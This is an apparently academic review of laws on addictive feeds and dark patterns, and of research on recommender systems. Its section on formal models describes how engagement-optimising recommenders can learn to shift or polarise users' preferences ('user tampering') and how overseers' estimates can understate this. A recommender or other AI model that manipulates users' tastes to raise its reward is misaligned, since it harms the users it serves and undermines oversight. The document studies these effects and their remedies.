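Such a broad trigger also gives the state a lot of power over what people see. The same provisions require services to promote "mainstream values", so an authority that can order a company to make its feed less addictive can also order it to favour approved opinions. Other countries could adopt the duties on addiction and explanation without the duty on values, but they would still have to limit what a regulator may demand of a ranking.

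California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, use a narrower definition. They restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. An addictive feed selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Search results and posts from accounts the child follows are generally exempt, provided the service doesn't use other data about the child to rank them. Both laws also restrict nighttime notifications.

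The definition depends on personal data. A feed that showed every child the same most-watched videos would fall outside it, even with autoplay and infinite scrolling. California's law also excludes services where users interact only through purchases or product reviews, so it would not apply to the headphones. With parental consent, a platform can rank a child's feed for any objective.

These laws, unlike European ones, also face the constitutional objection that ordering posts may be a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. If later courts treat such feeds as less protected, a platform's free speech claim would be weaker the more its feed simply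 maximised predicted engagement. Most feeds both respond to user behaviour and apply content standards, since they also demote posts that break the platform's rules.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged SB 976 in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law, but it blocked a provision on hiding like counts from children by default. The court found that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, so NetChoice could not argue the point on behalf of all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits in November 2025. To win under the court's reasoning, each company would have to show how its feed expresses its own judgment. That would probably mean disclosing more about the ranking than any of the EU's disclosure rules require.

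California's September 2026 law on under-16s avoids part of this dispute because it restricts features rather than ranking. A platform would find it harder to argue that autoplay expresses an opinion than that ranking does.

### Interface design under the Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA, 2026) would also regulate features. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital services. It would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, whether or not the trader uses AI and however many users it has. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, and by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

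Consumer law usually asks whether a practice distorted a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. That test is hard to apply to a free feed, where users don't buy anything. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. If someone means to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour, an authority could then ask whether the design distorted the decision to stay. The Commission had already interpreted the 2005 directive this way, but its interpretation is easier to dispute than a provision would be.

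Even so, the test applies to one decision at a time. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), which predates the proposal, argues that infinite scroll, autoplay and heavy personalisation gradually wear people down and change their goals, so rules about individual decisions can't deal with them adequately. This is a real difficulty, because a user may make a free and well-informed choice to watch each video and still regret the hour spent.

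Article 10 bans interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. It therefore covers the shop with its own stock. Because the ban depends on a design's likely effect, it would also cover a deceptive sign-up screen that nobody planned but that won an automated test.

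An annex blacklists ten practices as unfair in all circumstances, so regulators don't have to prove their effect in each case. The Commission could extend the list without a new law. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, none of which concerns the order of products. A manipulative ranking might still break the general ban, since Article 10 also applies to how a trader organises an interface. But if a shop lists real headphones at their real prices in an order that suits the shop, it is hard to call the page deceptive unless the shop misrepresents the order, for example by labelling it "best for you".

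The proposed DFA and the DSA may also each defer to the other. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces exempts whatever the 2005 directive covers, and under the DFA, references to that directive would become references to the DFA. Yet Busch and colleagues report that the DFA is meant to yield to the DSA where the two overlap. If continued scrolling counts as a transactional decision, much of a platform's feed design would fall in that overlap. Parliament and the Council would need to say which law takes precedence.

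Companies also dislike the overlap. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents a warning from the industry association CCIA Europe that data protection, consumer and market authorities would all supervise similar practices. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, so uncertainty about which rule applies could be expensive.

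### The off switch for addictive features

The DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 17 of the DFA would require services to let users switch off features that are designed, or can reasonably be expected, to encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among these features. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (Cailian Press, 2026), a Chinese news agency's report on a leaked draft, describes the AI interactions as those in which a system simulates a relationship to keep the user engaged. Article 17 would thus apply the same rule to a companion chatbot and a video feed, because both can keep people longer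 than they intended.

These lists of features don't include personalised recommendation. By contrast, the Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok named its highly personalised recommender system alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The general wording of Article 17 might still cover a recommender system if the operator could foresee that it would encourage compulsive use, and the Commission could add recommender systems to the list later. Otherwise, a user could switch off autoplay and endless scrolling and still get a feed ranked to maximise the time they spend on it. The DFA's rules on personalisation cover advertising and prices, not the order of ordinary posts or products.

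The switch has drawn criticism from two sides. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a US think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It argues that if encouraging "excessive" use is enough, books and television might also count as addictive design.

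The lack of a diagnosis matters less than ITIF suggests, because the DFA is a consumer law. An authority that acts against a misleading price doesn't have to show that shoppers became ill, and Article 17 refers to compulsive or excessive use without requiring a disorder. ITIF's complaint about "excessive" is harder to answer. Time spent isn't enough to determine whether use is excessive, since someone may watch a film for two hours and be glad of it. An A/B test can show that autoplay makes people watch 20 minutes more per day, but not whether they wanted to. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a report by the Commission's own research service, also acknowledges gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

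Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in. That figure is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

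*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, defended the choice by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. This is a fair argument for offering streaks, but it doesn't show that they should be on by default, since people who like them could turn them on themselves. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak fears that the rule will become another "stupid cookie banner". Article 29 could help because it bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, and a switch that took six confusing screens to find would be an obvious target.

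An off switch fits the evidence if ITIF is right, since people who enjoy autoplay can keep it with little inconvenience. It may do too little if EDRi is right about the harm, because the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it. Whether a switch is enough therefore depends largely on how many users change such settings when they can. A prominent choice on first use, with neither option preselected, would be a compromise, though it would add another screen.

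The Commission estimates that the whole proposal would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. Cailian Press puts the yearly cost to businesses at €678 million. Both figures cover everything from subscription traps to game purchases, so we can't tell from them whether Article 17 alone is worthwhile. The value of lost time also depends on which hours of scrolling people wish they had spent on something else.

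The KIDS Act would ban addictive features outright for children, according to Stroebele Romero. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the Commission has also announced plans to keep children under 13 off social media. A ban avoids the problem of off switches that nobody uses, but it requires services to know which users are children. EDRi objects that rules only for minors would lead to age checks in more places. Where a practice harms everyone, it would prefer a ban that covers all users.

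### AI agents under the same proposal

The DFA's rules on AI agents don't depend on conversation either. They cover any "automated system", which Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. This would include a program that reorders washing powder without conversing with its user, but not a recommender system, because its output has no legal effect until someone buys.

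Article 26 would require the agent's provider to let the consumer choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (for example those above a set price), or none. The only exception is when the provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose to confirm none.

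Suppose a manufacturer pays a marketplace to list its headphones first on its results page. The marketplace only has to disclose that the placement is paid. If an agent proposes the same headphones because the manufacturer paid the agent's provider, the agent has to disclose the payment and wait for approval. The stricter rule makes sense because a shopper looking at a results page still has to decide to buy, while an autonomous agent that didn't wait for approval would already have spent the money.

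But the agent may instead have found the headphones by searching the marketplace and taking the first result. In that case its provider received nothing and may have no conflict of interest, so the exception would probably not apply. The agent could buy the headphones without asking, and the buyer would never see the page with the label.

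## Formal models of optimisers that change what users want

The AI Act's ban on manipulation can cover techniques that a system learns in training. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulated users to work out how a recommender system could learn such techniques. Much of this work concerns preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. If a system's objective counts future clicks, and users with certain tastes click more, the system may be able to raise its score by changing users' tastes.

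In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) define agents as systems that optimise an objective in an environment. This broad definition would include a feed that never books or buys anything. They note that the objective and the environment together create secondary objectives. A recommender's environment includes its users, so changing them can become a secondary objective.

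### Calm and stirring items

Suppose a feed shows a user one item in each of 20 rounds. The probability that the user clicks a calm item stays at 0.5. For stirring items, such as angry political posts, it starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 each time the feed shows one, up to 0.8.

A system that maximises the next click shows a calm item, because the user clicks on it with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a stirring item. Calm items don't change the user, so the system makes the same choice every round and gets 10 clicks on average. A system that plans over all 20 rounds shows only stirring items. Their click probability rises from 0.40 to 0.75 over the first eight rounds and is 0.8 in the other twelve, so the system gets 4.6 + 9.6 = 14.2 clicks on average.

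The second system has no explicit goal of changing the user. Both systems optimise for clicks and differ only in how many rounds ahead they plan. Showing stirring items gets 0.15 fewer clicks than the other strategy over the first two rounds, but the two strategies are level at 2.5 clicks after five rounds. Planning six rounds ahead is therefore enough to make stirring items the better choice.

The same numbers would fit either a listener who comes to love opera after hearing it a few times or someone who becomes angrier about politics, so they don't show that the change is bad.

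### Systems that plan ahead

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this result. Their theorem covers a simple class of models in which a user can switch from one set of preferences to another but can't switch back. If the changed user would give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the user. In the example, the long-run average is 0.8 for the changed user and 0.5 for the unchanged user.

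Systems that plan in this way usually rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if influencing the user could raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits tampering only if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

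To test whether a recommender system would exploit the chance to change what users want, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation had five users. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click posts from their own side, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

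The system learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked but which moved them further left. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it showed that user what they already liked.

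A much cruder system earned a similar reward. It recommended posts at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a largely harmless one earned about as much. But the result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a ban on tampering would reduce the platform's reward only slightly.

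### Hidden incentives in short-sighted systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why using only systems that maximise the immediate response may not be enough to avoid the problem. It defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and as hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. A short horizon can hide the incentive to change users without removing it, and a change in the training method can reveal it again.

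Their toy model is a news site whose recommender predicts which kind of article a visitor will click. The model assumes that seeing an article at the top of the page makes people more interested in its topic, and that people return more often if the top article suits them. In one version, the recommender learns from each click. In the other, 20 recommenders train in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst fifth. None of them plans ahead, but this selection step can favour recommenders that happen to make their users easier to predict.

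With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Selection led to more change than ordinary training only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and to less change below that level.

An ordinary A/B test could have a similar effect. Suppose a company compares a calm feed with a stirring one for 20 rounds and keeps whichever gets more clicks. The stirring feed wins 14.2 to 10, although neither version plans anything. If the test stopped after four rounds, the calm feed would win 2.0 to 1.9. The length of the test has the same effect as a planning horizon. An overseer who examined only the ranking model would miss this effect.

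A short-sighted system, which optimises only for the next click, can also shift users by accident. If the feed in the example occasionally shows a random item to collect data, the user will eventually have seen three stirring items. The next stirring item then has a click probability of 0.55, so the system will choose it and keep choosing stirring items.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, where a model does better by predicting people's existing behaviour more accurately, from steering, where it does better by moving people towards behaviour that suits its objective. Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the behaviour observed after the previous one was deployed. If people's responses don't change too much from one model to the next, and some technical conditions hold, this process settles at a stable point, where the model is the best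 fit for the data it generates.

A stable point may not be the best result available to the platform, since a different model might change users in a more profitable way. Retraining alone therefore doesn't search for the best way to change users, though it can entrench a change that has already happened. The long-run incentive returns when someone repeatedly compares retrained models on a long-run metric and keeps the best one.

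### When behaviour is a poor guide to wants

A feed can also serve people badly without changing what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

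In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app and gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side reacts faster and moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the thoughtful side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during one item, the averages are:

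session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after that. The following table gives the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 20 |
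| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 items | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 items | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double the length of a session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform can vary only moreishness, maximising session length leads to the last row, where the user gets no net benefit. Any further increase in moreishness would make the user stop opening the app, so engagement would rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

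Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. These conditions may hold for a library of lectures, but they seem less likely to hold for short videos. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions, especially on services that collect such data in large volumes.

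The complaint that feeds change users' tastes is easy to confuse with the complaint that feeds take up time users regret spending. In the calm and stirring example, the user's tastes change, and the user may end up perfectly content with the new ones. In this model, the user's tastes never change, and the user regrets the extra time. Asking people whether they are satisfied could reveal the regret but might miss the change in tastes.

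### What the remedies cost

In the example, a system with a short horizon gives up 4.2 of the 14.2 clicks, and it may also create a different problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less later. A system that maximises the next click always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually reduces engagement, as lost trust does, but makes things worse when the change permanently increases engagement.

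Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the incentive hidden by moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in their news model.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that ignores any reward gained by changing the user. In the example, it could score every stirring item at 0.4, the chance that the user would click it after seeing only calm items. The system would then choose calm items. That chance is hard to estimate once the user has changed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify these effects, so a platform would have to rely on assumptions about how tastes develop. The system could still change users as a side effect.

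A penalty discourages preference shifts without ruling them out. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then added two terms to the recommender's objective. One measures how engaging the chosen items would have been to users with their original preferences, and the other measures the same for users who had seen a random feed. The table shows the results when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences.

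| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by original preferences | Judged by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%, to slightly below the short-sighted system's, but made the recommendations suit users' original tastes far better. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction as the long-run one, though less strongly.

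A platform would have to estimate these scores, because it can't observe preferences directly. In one test, the estimated total for an unpenalised system was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system higher, but an overseer relying on them would have thought the unpenalised system much safer than it was.

The choice of baseline also matters. In the calm and stirring example, a random feed would show about ten stirring items in 20 rounds, and eight are enough to bring the user to 0.8, so most of the shift would look natural against that baseline. Measuring the shift from the user's original preferences avoids this, but if the penalty counts only as much as engagement, stirring items still score higher, 22.2 to 20. Calm items score higher only if the penalty's weight is above 2.1. Original preferences also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out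 that someone who became interested in politics on their own would be poorly served by a system that relied on an old model of their tastes.

A more ambitious remedy is to optimise for what users would endorse, but people may endorse different things before and after their preferences change. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious weakness in each. Judging by a person's original preferences can prevent them from growing, while judging by their final preferences rewards the system for persuading them to want something else. The most cautious option allows only strategies that leave the person at least as well off by every set of preferences they might come to have. When those preferences conflict, the only strategy left may be to do nothing.

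Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this work by dividing preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They argue that designers should govern how a system influences all of these over time, so that people's values develop in ways they endorse on reflection. This division describes a person more realistically than a single click probability does, but a platform can learn little about identity or values from clicks, so it would need other data.

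Kleinberg and colleagues suggest estimating moreishness by surveying people about how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they actually stayed. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so the researchers would use surveys to check whether engagement is a fair measure, rather than to rank every item.

Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions this leaves them better off, even though they consume less content. But they have to notice the drift, and the user in the calm and stirring example might never notice it.

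### How far the models apply to real feeds

These models show that a recommender can have an incentive to change what users want, but not how often real feeds do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their five users, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) chose a setting in which a system optimising for the long run would have a reason to manipulate people. Newer simulations represent users with language models instead of simple formulas. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a personality and a memory. The simulated users in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) don't remember earlier posts, and the paper says it is still an open question how closely such simulations match human behaviour.

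A second doubt is whether deployed systems optimise for outcomes far enough ahead to create an incentive to change what users want. Many rankers predict only the response to the next item, but some companies now aim for longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that used early signals, including "rabbit hole" browsing, to increase long-term engagement and retention in live A/B tests. The incentive therefore exists in at least one real system, though higher retention may simply mean that people liked the recommendations more.

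Even a ranker that predicts only immediate reactions may be part of a system that searches for settings with longer-term effects. When Meta tunes Instagram's weights to increase sessions, it could select a setting that makes people more inclined to come back. But Krueger and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation, the method Meta uses, gives less control over what a model learns than copying whole models, as their news experiment did. Their result is a reason to check systems like Instagram's for preference shift, but weak evidence that it happens there.

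How much a platform could gain also depends on how easily it can influence people. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little power to steer its users can't do much better than it would by ordinary prediction. In the paper's model, two competing services that are perfect substitutes have no such power, because users can leave. But social networks are poor substitutes for each other when someone's friends use only one of them.

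Engagement with a topic can rise without anyone's tastes changing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how temporarily showing people more of one category can change their feeds long after the extra exposure ends. The system had rarely shown them that category, so it had underestimated their interest, and their responses corrected the estimate. If a platform's logs showed a user's clicks on stirring items rising from 40% to 80%, the user's tastes might have changed, or the system might have got better at picking the stirring items they had always liked. To tell which, researchers would have to randomise what people see and then measure what they want outside the feed.

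## Experiments on defaults, prompts and deceptive interfaces

Researchers can randomise a sign-up screen much more easily than a feed, and they can measure the result by counting who signs up. Most experiments on choice architecture have therefore tested one screen or one letter at a time. These experiments show how much the presentation of a choice matters when nobody is talking with the user, but they can't show whether a feed changes people's tastes.

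### An identity-theft plan that was hard to refuse

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, provided the first public evidence of how well dark patterns work. They surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, then told them they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free period. Participants were divided into groups that differed only in what they had to do to decline.

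The control group could accept or decline on one screen. The mild design preselected a "recommended" button for accepting and put refusal behind a button for other options. People who clicked that button then had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason. The aggressive design began the same way, but people who kept refusing had to read pages about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results in a presentation to California's privacy agency:

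| Group | Kept the plan | Kept the plan, counting people who quit the experiment as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

Roughly 15 of every 26 people in the mild group who kept the plan would have declined it on the plain screen. The difference between the two columns implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group quit partway through.

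The aggressive design also made people angry, while the mild one caused no comparable backlash. People who accepted on the first screen had the same experience in both groups, so the anger probably came from those who tried to refuse. The mild design required a few clicks from them, whereas the aggressive one made them sit through delays they could easily recognise as pressure. People who had kept the plan by mistake had not yet seen a bill.

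A company that measured only sign-ups would choose the aggressive design. If it also measured complaints and departures, it might prefer the mild one, which would still more than double its sign-ups and give customers little reason to contact a regulator. The mild design also affected less educated people more than well-educated ones, which a company would miss if it looked only at total sign-ups.

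According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards. That makes the result more convincing than answers about an imaginary purchase. In a second experiment, a fee of about $39 a month deterred hardly more people than a fee of about $9, which suggests that many weren't considering the cost at all.

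### Which patterns change choices

Both designs combined several patterns, so the first experiment can't show which pattern mattered most. Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment tested patterns separately, and other researchers have since done the same in different settings.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two earlier experiments, with about 240 people each, on preselection, visual emphasis and obstruction (making one option harder to reach). Designs that favoured tracking made little difference, because most people accepted every request regardless of the design. The researchers then reversed the designs to favour privacy, which left more room for choices to change.

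Such experiments have other weaknesses. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) warns that many have small samples and that years of cookie banners have trained people to click "accept". Participants may also share data more freely because they trust the researchers to protect it.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) avoided some of these problems by having participants install a browser extension that randomised the cookie banners they saw during ordinary browsing. Lin (2026) explains in *Designing Consent* that the study separated three designs: hiding options behind extra clicks, putting the preferred option first, and highlighting it in colour. Even with plain banners, people accepted all cookies more than half the time.

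*SusBench*, the benchmark for AI agents, also included a study of 29 people. The researchers inserted nine types of dark pattern into real consumer websites, and most participants didn't notice that anyone had altered the pages.

| Setting | Patterns with the clearest effects | Patterns with little or less effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-theft plan, second experiment | Hidden information, trick questions, obstruction | "Act now" messages |
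| Cookie requests that favoured privacy | Preselection, obstruction | Visual emphasis |
| Cookie banners during ordinary browsing | Options hidden behind an extra click | Order and colour of the buttons |
| Patterns added to real websites | Preselection, trick wording, hidden information | More obvious pressure |

The patterns that worked best either kept people from noticing something or made refusal take more effort. Obvious pressure did less, perhaps because people recognise it and discount it. An overseer who looked mainly for flashing timers and warnings about low stock could therefore miss the more effective designs. (The weak effect of button order concerns a banner with a few options and says little about the order of a long results page.)

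*Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, 2022) tested three common dark patterns separately and found that each made people more inclined to buy on impulse. But the purchases were hypothetical, so participants could say they would buy something without spending any money. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published evidence that nagging works on its own. Although nagging is easy to notice, each repeated request adds to the effort of refusing.

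Kugler and colleagues had more than 1,700 people sign up for a mock video-streaming service to test whether people who are trying to protect their privacy can get past dark patterns without help from the law. A substantial minority could, but several patterns still worked on participants who were told to choose the most private settings and understood the instructions. This weakens the argument that people fall for such designs only because they don't care about the outcome. When the option to stop the sale of their data was easy to see, a large majority used it.

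### The dispute over the average nudge

Governments and charities use many of the same techniques for purposes such as increasing vaccination or saving energy. Hundreds of trials of these nudges give broader evidence on how much choice architecture can change behavior.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. After a correction to the published data, the average effect was d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By a common conversion, an effect of 0.43 would raise the share of people who take up an offer from 26% to about 43%. The effects of Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild and aggressive designs were about 0.6 and nearly 1 on the same scale.

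Studies with clear positive results are more likely to be published than others, and this publication bias can make the average of published studies too high. Suppose 100 teams test a reminder that raises take-up from 20% to 21%, each comparing 500 people who get the reminder with 500 who don't. Groups of this size can differ by several points through chance alone, so a team needs an increase of about 5 points for a statistically significant result. About six teams will get one, mostly through luck, and their average estimate will be about 6 points. If those six publish and only one in ten of the others do, the published average will be nearly 3 points, although the true effect is 1.

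Mertens and colleagues saw signs of publication bias in their data, since small studies reported larger effects than big ones. They judged the bias moderate and kept the uncorrected average as their main result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues considered it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They reanalysed the same data by combining several models of how the bias might work, giving more weight to those that fit best.

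| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels or comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults or the effort an option takes | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

An effect of 0.04 would raise take-up from 26% to only about 27%. But the paper's title is stronger than its result. Overall, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect, and the most precise results alone gave weak evidence for one. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information, at 34 to 1, and fairly strong for assistance, at 9 to 1. For structure, the evidence was close to even, but the most precise results favoured an effect by about 3 to 1.

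Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on how much the effects vary. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie within about 1.0 of the average, though some of that spread may come from the bias itself.

The corrections depend on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies that many nudges backfired in trials nobody published. Those trials may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates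 an average of 0.37 after correction, with a wide margin of error. An average of positive results is a poor guide to the effect of a typical nudge, but the analysis makes it hard to maintain that all the strong results are flukes.

Some individual figures also need checking. The largest effect that Replication Index found in the data, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of a main course on some days. Many customers finished the dish and so had the same score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80, which is still large.

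DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, relied less on statistical corrections. They obtained the records of two teams that test nudges for US federal and local government. The teams had recorded every trial, whatever the result, so publication bias could not distort the average effect.

| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
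| Typical (median) group size | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimated in their 2020 working paper that academic trials without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, with a large margin of error. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

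Another criticism of the academic average of 8.7 points is that it combines trials that have little in common. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that such averages are often meaningless. This is a good reason not to use 8.7 points to predict the effect of any particular design. The criticism matters less for the comparison with government trials, because those trials show directly that a typical letter or email has a small effect at scale.

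### Why defaults and added effort hold up better

A reminder works only if someone reads it, accepts its point and then acts. Many people drop out at each step, and some of those who remain would have acted anyway. A default takes effect unless the person does something, so it affects people who are busy, undecided or not paying attention. Adding screens to the refusal process has a similar advantage, since nobody can refuse the offer without going through them.

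The evidence broadly fits this explanation. Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of defaults at 0.62, the largest of the nine techniques they compared, and cite an earlier meta-analysis that put it at 0.68. Neither figure is corrected for publication bias, so the true average is probably lower. But Szaszi and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of nudges, name defaults as one of the few exceptions. According to *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, an analysis of healthy-eating studies found that making healthy food easier to get did more than nutrition labels or attractive pictures.

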